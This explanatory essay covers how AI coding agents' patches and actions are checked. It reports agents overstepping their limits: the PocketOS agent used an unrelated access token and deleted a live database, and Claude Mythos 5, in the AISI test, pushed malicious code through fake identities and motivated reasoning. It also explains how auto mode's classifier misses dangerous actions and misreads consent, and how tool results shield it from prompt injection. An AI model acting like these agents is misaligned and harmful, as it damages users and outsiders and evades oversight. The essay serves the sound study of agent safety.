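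Suppose a team merges code whenever it passes the functional tests. Assume that passing means the feature works, so $q = 1$, and that a working feature is worth 1. Of Claude's working solutions, 79% had a security hole, so $h = 0.79$. Under the rule for acting, merging then does more harm than good on average if the harm from a hole is greater than about 1.3. Many security holes do far more harm than the feature is worth.

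That value of $h$ is too high for ordinary code, though. Zhao and colleagues warn that a user who accepts solutions after functional tests will introduce a vulnerability around 80 per cent of the time, but they chose features where a human programmer had already introduced one. On the same tasks, the original human code would have scored 100 per cent for function and zero for security. If only one working patch in 50 had a hole, merging on functional tests would be worthwhile as long as the harm from a hole was less than 50 times the value of the feature. That may be fine for a button colour, but a login system needs the second set of tests. The newest model in the experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so later models may also do better.

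### Grading for the merge

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure whether a patch is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified in advance what they would require of a patch. Some requirements are *blockers*, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. The others, such as readability, affect only the score.

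The grading uses ordinary tests, limits on which files a patch may touch, and a language model that reviews the code's quality. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes while the bug is still present cannot detect it. To find weak spots in the grading, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then checks that a valid but unusual solution passes.

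A patch can behave correctly and still fail a blocker. In one task, a single function had to handle every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users see the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output would detect the difference. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

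Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks from more projects, including security patches, and 43 per cent more blockers than the previous version. Scores fell sharply, from 54.6 per cent to 45.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer at launch, and from 44.2 to 17.7 for Kimi K3. The gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to almost 28. The added requirements put more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug also exists in a similar part of the code that the request didn't mention.

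Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1 per cent, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. More computing time did not always raise Fable's score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

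The 49.1 per cent is an average score, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores up to 100 per cent on the whole rubric. The average could be 49.1 because half the patches cleared the blockers with nearly full marks, or because 70 per cent did with marks of about 70. At least 49.1 per cent of the patches must have cleared them, so at most about half failed.

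This is good evidence that current models still often produce patches that a maintainer would send back. It can't show whether the gap that METR measured has narrowed, because the tasks are much harder and no maintainer reads the individual patches. Blockers include both bugs and design faults, so a zero doesn't show why a patch failed, a problem that Dent's simulated emergency department also had.

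### Could a fuller specification do both jobs?

A sceptic could say that the two checks give different results only because the requests left out requirements. If the Django request had included the requirement that a failed login take equally long for every username, the agent's function would have been incorrect. If the other request had included the requirement that every line of a warning go through the new function, the patch from Claude Opus 4.8 would have been incorrect too. On this view, maintainers who write down everything they care about need only a correctness check.

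This is right for any hazard someone has already identified, and both benchmarks depend on it. The SusVibes security tests turn "this login is safe from timing attacks" into a pass or a fail, and the FrontierCode blockers do the same for design. Projects should write tests for as many known hazards as they can, because software can rerun the tests on every patch, while a tired reviewer may forget to check for a hazard.

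Somebody first has to identify the hazard by asking what could go wrong if people used the code. Each security test in SusVibes exists because a project accepted code with a security hole that somebody later noticed. Even experts with plenty of time leave gaps. In 80 per cent of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle cases that the original missed. During one automated audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's own version, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

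Zhao and colleagues also tried telling the agent, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, exactly which type of weakness to avoid. The standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. With the added detail, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, or from about 22 tasks to 28. The share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly, from 57.0 to 55.4 per cent.

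In another version, the agent first picked the likely weaknesses from a list. It chose about seven per task, though usually only one was relevant, and still often missed it. The share of secure solutions rose to 14.5 per cent, but the share of working solutions fell to 50.0 per cent. Some solutions that had been working and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected the feature.

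These results are stronger evidence against short hints than against full specifications. Naming a weakness gives a model much less information than stating an exact requirement with a test attached, and Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful instructions. A current model given the timing requirement in writing would probably meet it.

But writing such instructions takes a lot of work. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark that asks for a faster version of a software library. Its instructions even specify how to treat the number 1 and the logical value "true" when both appear as labels. People use coding agents largely to avoid thinking through details like these, and someone who doesn't know about timing attacks can't ask for protection from them.

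Even a very thorough specification describes the code someone wanted when they wrote it. By the time the patch is ready, another contributor may have rebuilt the login system, or the one person who understood that part of the program may have left. A project could add "must be safe to merge today" to the specification, but testing a patch against that line would itself be an action check. Requiring authorisation doesn't remove the need for this check either. Software can confirm that a maintainer has clicked "approve", but the maintainer still has to decide whether to approve the patch.

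## Agents that pursued a task through harmful actions

Unlike a patch, which does nothing until a maintainer merges it, an agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone has looked at its work. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said it used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume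 held the production database of live customer records and its backups, and one call deleted everything in nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a full backup from three months earlier. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild their newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When Tom's Hardware published its article, Railway had not offered a way to recover the missing data.

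Almost all of this comes from Crane's post. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relies on the same post, so the two articles don't confirm each other. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* adds that the outage lasted 30 hours, but its text is labeled as AI-generated.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a language model that has to explain a past action will write something plausible whether or not that is what led to the action. A session log could show whether the agent opened the documentation, but not why it went ahead with the deletion.

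If Crane's account is right, the agent falsely believed that the volume belonged only to staging. Had that been true, PocketOS would have lost only a test copy. The agent could have checked with almost no effort.

The agent also lacked authorisation, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its token worked across all environments, which made the deletion possible but didn't authorise it. Asking first might not have been enough, though. If the agent had asked to delete "the staging volume", a busy engineer could have approved it because of the same false belief. A useful request would have had to show what the volume contained.

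Crane put more of the blame on Railway than on the agent. Railway's interface carried out destructive calls without requiring confirmation, and it kept backups on the same volume as the data. As a result, the agent's bad guess led to the loss of three months of records.

The rule for acting shows how much the backups mattered. Suppose that fixing the credentials had a benefit of 1 and losing the live data a harm of 10,000. Deleting the volume would then make sense only if the agent was more than 99.99 per cent sure that it held only staging data. With a recent backup stored elsewhere, the harm might have been 50, and the agent would have needed to be about 98 per cent sure. A guess doesn't justify even that much confidence, so the agent should have checked in either case.

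### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

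In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and created fake identities to press for approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the agent then tried to make it look safe. The maintainer never approved the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

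AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the only intended solution. But in other runs, agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, counts 9 of the model's 43 runs as including unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The later case departed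 somewhat less from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

### Judging an action and choosing it

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. So the attack might also have come from a false belief, like the one about the staging volume. If so, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the full history with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.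 They either let the model continue from each edited summary, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared a harmful action.

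The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Stating a prohibition therefore did far more to prevent attacks than stating the facts that made the attack wrong. But 3 in 25 is a high rate of violating an explicit prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

A model that is good at judging whether actions are harmful may still choose to take harmful ones. An overseer who asks a model whether it would be wrong to attack a stranger's software project tests only its judgement. The size of the gap between a model's judgement and its actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

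Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12 per cent of its responses, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world around it was artificial, although it had been released in June 2026. In 17 per cent, it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real stranger. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is what was in doubt.

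The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they say their evidence for that cause is indirect. The pattern resembles the earlier finding that small models change their probability estimates when they learn the consequences of a decision, but here the pressure came from the task itself.

An overseer could use the model's better judgement by asking a separate copy about each action and blocking any action the copy calls harmful. This would probably have stopped most of the attacks in the replays with many clarifications. It would have worked much less well in the original incident, where the model had no clarifications. The copy would also need to see the evidence without the agent's interpretation of it, because Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. Anthropic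 found a similar weakness in one of its own incidents, where its monitor would probably have missed the attack because the agent's mistaken reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the problem was more widespread. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when a model didn't try, why not.

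| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
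| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 refrained mainly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. GPT-6 Astra's zero is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly claimed in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement in its newer models. AISI can't rule out that these models behaved well because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

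The results were less encouraging in replays of the original incident, which began with an attack already under way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did, though its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions a separate Anthropic assessment that found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. A model's rate clearly depends heavily on the scenario, so the 0.3 per cent is not a general estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would act this way.

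### Whether the output shows the danger

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training a model to refuse harmful requests is the wrong approach for agents. They distinguish harmful content from harmful actions. Disinformation is equally harmful no matter who asks for it, so a filter can in principle detect it by reading the text. But the same command to delete user 7731 may be routine or disastrous, so its text alone doesn't show whether it is harmful.

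They argue that the difference lies in two facts outside the command. One is authority. If $A$ is the authority that the user granted and $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ exercises, the action stays within bounds only if

$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A.$$

The other is whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent read the request in a web page or email that an attacker wrote. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the model never receives the information it would need. They want software outside the model to record the permissions the user granted and check each action against them.

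The first half of the argument is right about PocketOS, because nobody could tell from the text of the deletion call that it was unauthorised or that the volume held live data. But the conclusion about training does not follow, because a model processes much more than its own output. Its input usually includes the user's request and often shows where a document came from.

In Li and Zhao's opening example, an agent reads a document containing a request to "demonstrate" account deletion by removing user 7731. A model without defence training refuses. A version trained to resist such attacks deletes the account because the request has none of the suspicious wording it learned to look for. It complies in 78 per cent of attacks of this kind. This is good evidence that the defence training was bad, and it is also evidence that the ordinary model had enough in its input to recognise the problem.

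The AISI replays support the same conclusion. Adding the prohibition to the summary cut attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, so a model that has information about its authority can act on it. The three remaining attacks are a good reason to have outside enforcement as well.

Sometimes the danger is visible in the output. The developer who warned about Mythos 5's code had no access to AISI's instructions and did not need them to see that the code was malicious. The fake identities were deceptive whatever the exercise allowed. Permission can still matter in such cases, because a security tester may write malicious code for a system whose owner has agreed to the test. A reviewer who sees dangerous code can tell that someone should check for permission, but not whether the owner gave it. Other outputs, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would be unacceptable whatever permission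 a user had. Li and Zhao allow for such cases by listing, as an open problem, which safety properties belong in the model because the harm is in the output.

Their definition of a safe action also leaves out side effects. It requires that the action do what the user intended, stay within the granted authority and not be controlled by an attacker. Deleting the duplicate customer records could meet all three conditions and still wreck the invoices, if the user wanted the deletion, had the right to order it and didn't know about the invoices.

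### Checks before execution

An action that can't easily be undone has to be checked before it runs. Two proposals from 2026 do this in very different ways.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking permission every time an agent calls a tool, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start. It traces authority from the user, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the agent, any helper agents and the tool. Each may pass on only the authority it has received. A second record tracks where information came from, so that text in an email does not carry the authority of the person who asked the agent to read it.

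At PocketOS, such a system would have checked whether a routine staging task authorized the deletion. It should have refused the call even though the token was valid and the agent believed the deletion was harmless. In the AISI exercise, it could have blocked contact with outsiders without determining whether Mythos 5 thought they were real.

This design is based on a review of 89 sources, not an experiment, so there are no measured rates of missed or wrongly blocked actions. The researchers also identify unsolved problems, including how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. For instance, an agent might be allowed to look up any one customer but not to copy the whole customer list, which it could still do one lookup at a time.

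The other proposal, *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), reports measurements but addresses the much narrower question of whether software can carry out an action as written. For a typed command, its checker tests whether the syntax is valid, the program exists and the program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. When it skipped one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0 per cent and it missed no more errors than before. A check typically takes under three milliseconds.

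Four-fifths of the commands in this benchmark were invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If 5 per cent of an agent's commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would trigger about 48 correct alarms and 67 false ones. Althoubi's suggested design accounts for this by blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program and merely warning about suspicious options. The two blocking checks caused no false alarms in the benchmark and caught half of the invalid commands.

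He also studied file edits, where an error can do damage without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone inserts a line above them first. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines, and the software reports success. In his tests, after a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did this, because the software rejected the edit if it couldn't find the text. A tool that uses this kind of matching and rejects unclear matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

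Althoubi's checker does not test whether a change is right or permitted, and he assumes an agent that makes mistakes rather than one that tries to get around the check. The PocketOS deletion was a valid call, so a checker that tested only its form would have allowed it. But his finding about edits suggests a better design for such calls. A storage provider could require an agent to state what it expects a volume to contain, and refuse to delete the volume if it contains anything else. The agent's false belief about staging would then have led to an error message instead of an outage.

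That would not have stopped Mythos 5, which sent its code to exactly the project it meant to attack. Stopping it required a limit on whom it could target, and someone has to set that limit before the agent starts. This is fairly easy for a security exercise with a fixed list of targets, but much harder for a request like "get the website working again", where the user can't foresee every step. Alternatively, a second model can judge whether each step fits the request, as a classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does.

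## An automatic permission check for a coding agent

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Until recently, it asked the developer by default to approve most of these actions one at a time. People who answer the same question dozens of times a day tend to stop reading it, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts.

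In auto mode, a monitor decides whether each risky action the agent proposes may run. The monitor is a second language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, and its current documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

The classifier checks an action for side harm and authorisation, not whether the agent's work is correct. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list, and the agent writes one that loses the last item. Auto mode should let the agent save the file and run it. If the agent writes a correct function but then tries to overwrite the project's shared history to tidy it up, auto mode should stop it. The classifier therefore ignores $q$, the chance that the output is correct, in the rule for acting. That rule includes side harm but leaves out authorisation.

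Tests and reviewers still have to find the missing item. By default, auto mode also stops the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, so the decision to merge stays with a maintainer.

### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode first sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Actions in the lowest tier, such as reading a file or searching for text, cannot change anything, so they run immediately. Actions that the user's settings narrowly permit also run immediately. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them.

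The middle tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, except for some protected files. These edits also run without review, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a developer can inspect and undo the changes. The database clean-up was worth running for the same reason once the shop had a backup it could restore.

The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It also reviews any task the agent hands to a helper agent. The helper takes its instructions from the agent instead of the user, so the classifier has to check beforehand that the user wanted the task done.

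The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can allow harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it can also allow dangerous ones.

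When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets permission prompts again.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads (*prompt injection*). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

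Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, using cases from its own offices. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did when it used a token from an unrelated file.

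### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, the exact commands the agent is trying to run. It does not read the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The current version also skips read-only lookups, and it also reads the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in a file for the agent.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files definitely belong to the agent. Even a sincere explanation can pass the agent's mistake on to the classifier. Anthropic found this weakness in its monitor after one of its own incidents.

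Withholding the tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, since an attacker would plant instructions in web pages and files. The agent still has to read those results, so a separate filter scans them first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks many of the facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine who owns the job or whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Its input shows only that the user never named the job, and in a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, that is a reason to block. Many such blocks will stop an agent that had found the right job.

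Anthropic also tried other combinations, and adding both the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own framing more influence. Because the test added both at once, it doesn't show how much the agent's messages alone hurt performance.

Another version read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The evidence of permission is in the user's messages, so without them the classifier can recognise a dangerous command but cannot determine whether anyone authorised it.

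Anthropic has since started supplying the classifier with some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Ordinary software does both checks, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account or on text that an attacker might have written.

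### The error rates in March 2026

A permission check's *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured the false negative rate on 52 real overeager actions by Claude Code and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. It measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

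| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would on average wrongly block about 850 safe ones and miss fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. The two stages together would wrongly block about 40 and miss nearly two. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 wrong blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action.

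The time saved on retries may not justify the second stage by itself. A wrong block usually makes the agent retry once, and if each retry took a minute, 810 of them would take under 14 hours. Deleting a production database can do far more harm than that delay. But wrong blocks also count towards the limit of twenty. With the first stage alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the developer would go back to clicking through prompts. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. So the second stage is worth having if developers would otherwise approve nearly everything, and less so if they would read each command carefully.

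The 17 per cent miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is uncertain because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so that stage may perform worse on new cases than its 6.6 per cent result here.

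### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it identified a command as a *force-push*, which overwrites a project's shared history. But it treated the user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent, although the user had never mentioned a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

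The action check therefore has to work out what the action would do, and then whether the user agreed to that. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. A classifier that was better at spotting danger would still have made most of these errors. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current rules, whether a user can authorise a dangerous action depends on the harm. Anthropic's configuration guide describes hard blocks, which nothing the user says in the conversation can lift. The built-in example is sending private data outside the organisation. Most other dangerous actions fall under soft blocks, which the user can lift by describing the exact action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval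 normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs new approval.

This is a sensible reading of consent, because someone who names the branch has probably thought about what will happen to it. But a user may name a branch without knowing that a colleague is still working on it. Hard blocks suit cases where the harm falls on people outside the conversation.

### People making the same decision

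Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned the tests in this part. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

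The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. A person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing as a second check, and the same could be true wherever a human signature is the safeguard, as with a physician's sign-off on AI advice.

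The study also supports the idea of fatigue. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Still, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own data may do better. The 89 per cent also comes without a false positive rate from the same study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, and no tester had asked for them. The study therefore mostly tested whether people and the classifier notice danger, and is much weaker evidence of how well either judges consent.

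Anthropic also reports that users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts for single actions, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people can exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. The low rejection rate for single actions is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Many people probably also reject plans because they are the wrong way to do the job, which is closer to checking correctness than safety. But if people read plans more carefully, a plan is a good place to ask them which records, branches or servers the agent may touch.

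The August post also compares manual approval with auto mode, but users chose their own modes, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

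Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 720 prompt injection attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time. The models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode added.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier itself by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and showed Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

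### Requests that leave the limits out

Independent tests produced much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as restarting services and clearing out old files. They made the user's goal clear in each task but deliberately left something else vague, such as which files the agent could delete or how risky the job was. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far, counting those that the tiers let through without sending them to the classifier. Of the overreaching actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3 per cent, and it wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones.

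These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's 17 per cent, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic collected actions that a person had noticed and objected to, many of them drastic, while the April test used actions that looked like a reasonable reading of a vague request. A developer who gives precise instructions should expect a rate closer to 17 per cent, but one who writes "clear out the old test files" on a shared system should worry about the April figure.

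In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to find out why the rates were so high. They tested newer versions of Claude Code alongside two other coding agents with automatic approval, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46 per cent) and 19 of 52 permitted actions (37 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

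The main cause was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved.

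The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to do. For example, it may delete only files in the development area that belong to a user called alex and to one named component. They then ran the same checkers on the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
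| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The first figure for Claude Code differs from 13 in 24 because the researchers repeated the test, and the classifier does not always give the same answer. In three tests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The effect of the added sentence is far larger than this variation.

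A stricter check usually misses fewer actions it should block but wrongly blocks more permitted ones, as the two stages of auto mode show. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error because it gave the checkers a fact they had lacked. Using a stronger model did not reduce both. When the researchers sent Claude Code's requests to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 in 24, but wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions. Opus had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

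Yang and colleagues' experiment also measured the effect of withholding tool results, using one common checking procedure with nine models. When the request did not state the limits, tool results did not help. The miss rate was 58 per cent without them and 62 per cent with them. When the request stated the limits, tool results cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 per cent. Evidence that a file belongs to someone else helps only if the checker has been told whether other people's files are off limits. For cancelling jobs by number, the miss rate fell from 60 to 4 per cent, because the owner's name appeared only in the tool results. Anthropic's choice to withhold tool results therefore raises the miss rate mainly when requests are precise about the limits.

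The original misses were partly excusable, because nobody had told the classifier the rule it was graded on. But Anthropic's stated policy is that whatever an agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that policy, the classifier should have blocked the deletion of someone else's files. It should also have blocked many permitted actions, because they came from the same vague request as the deletion.

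The best response to such a request is often to ask the user. Yang and colleagues recommend this when the scope is uncertain, though they did not measure how often an agent would have to interrupt. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That suits long unattended jobs, but the classifier then has to decide questions that only the user can answer.

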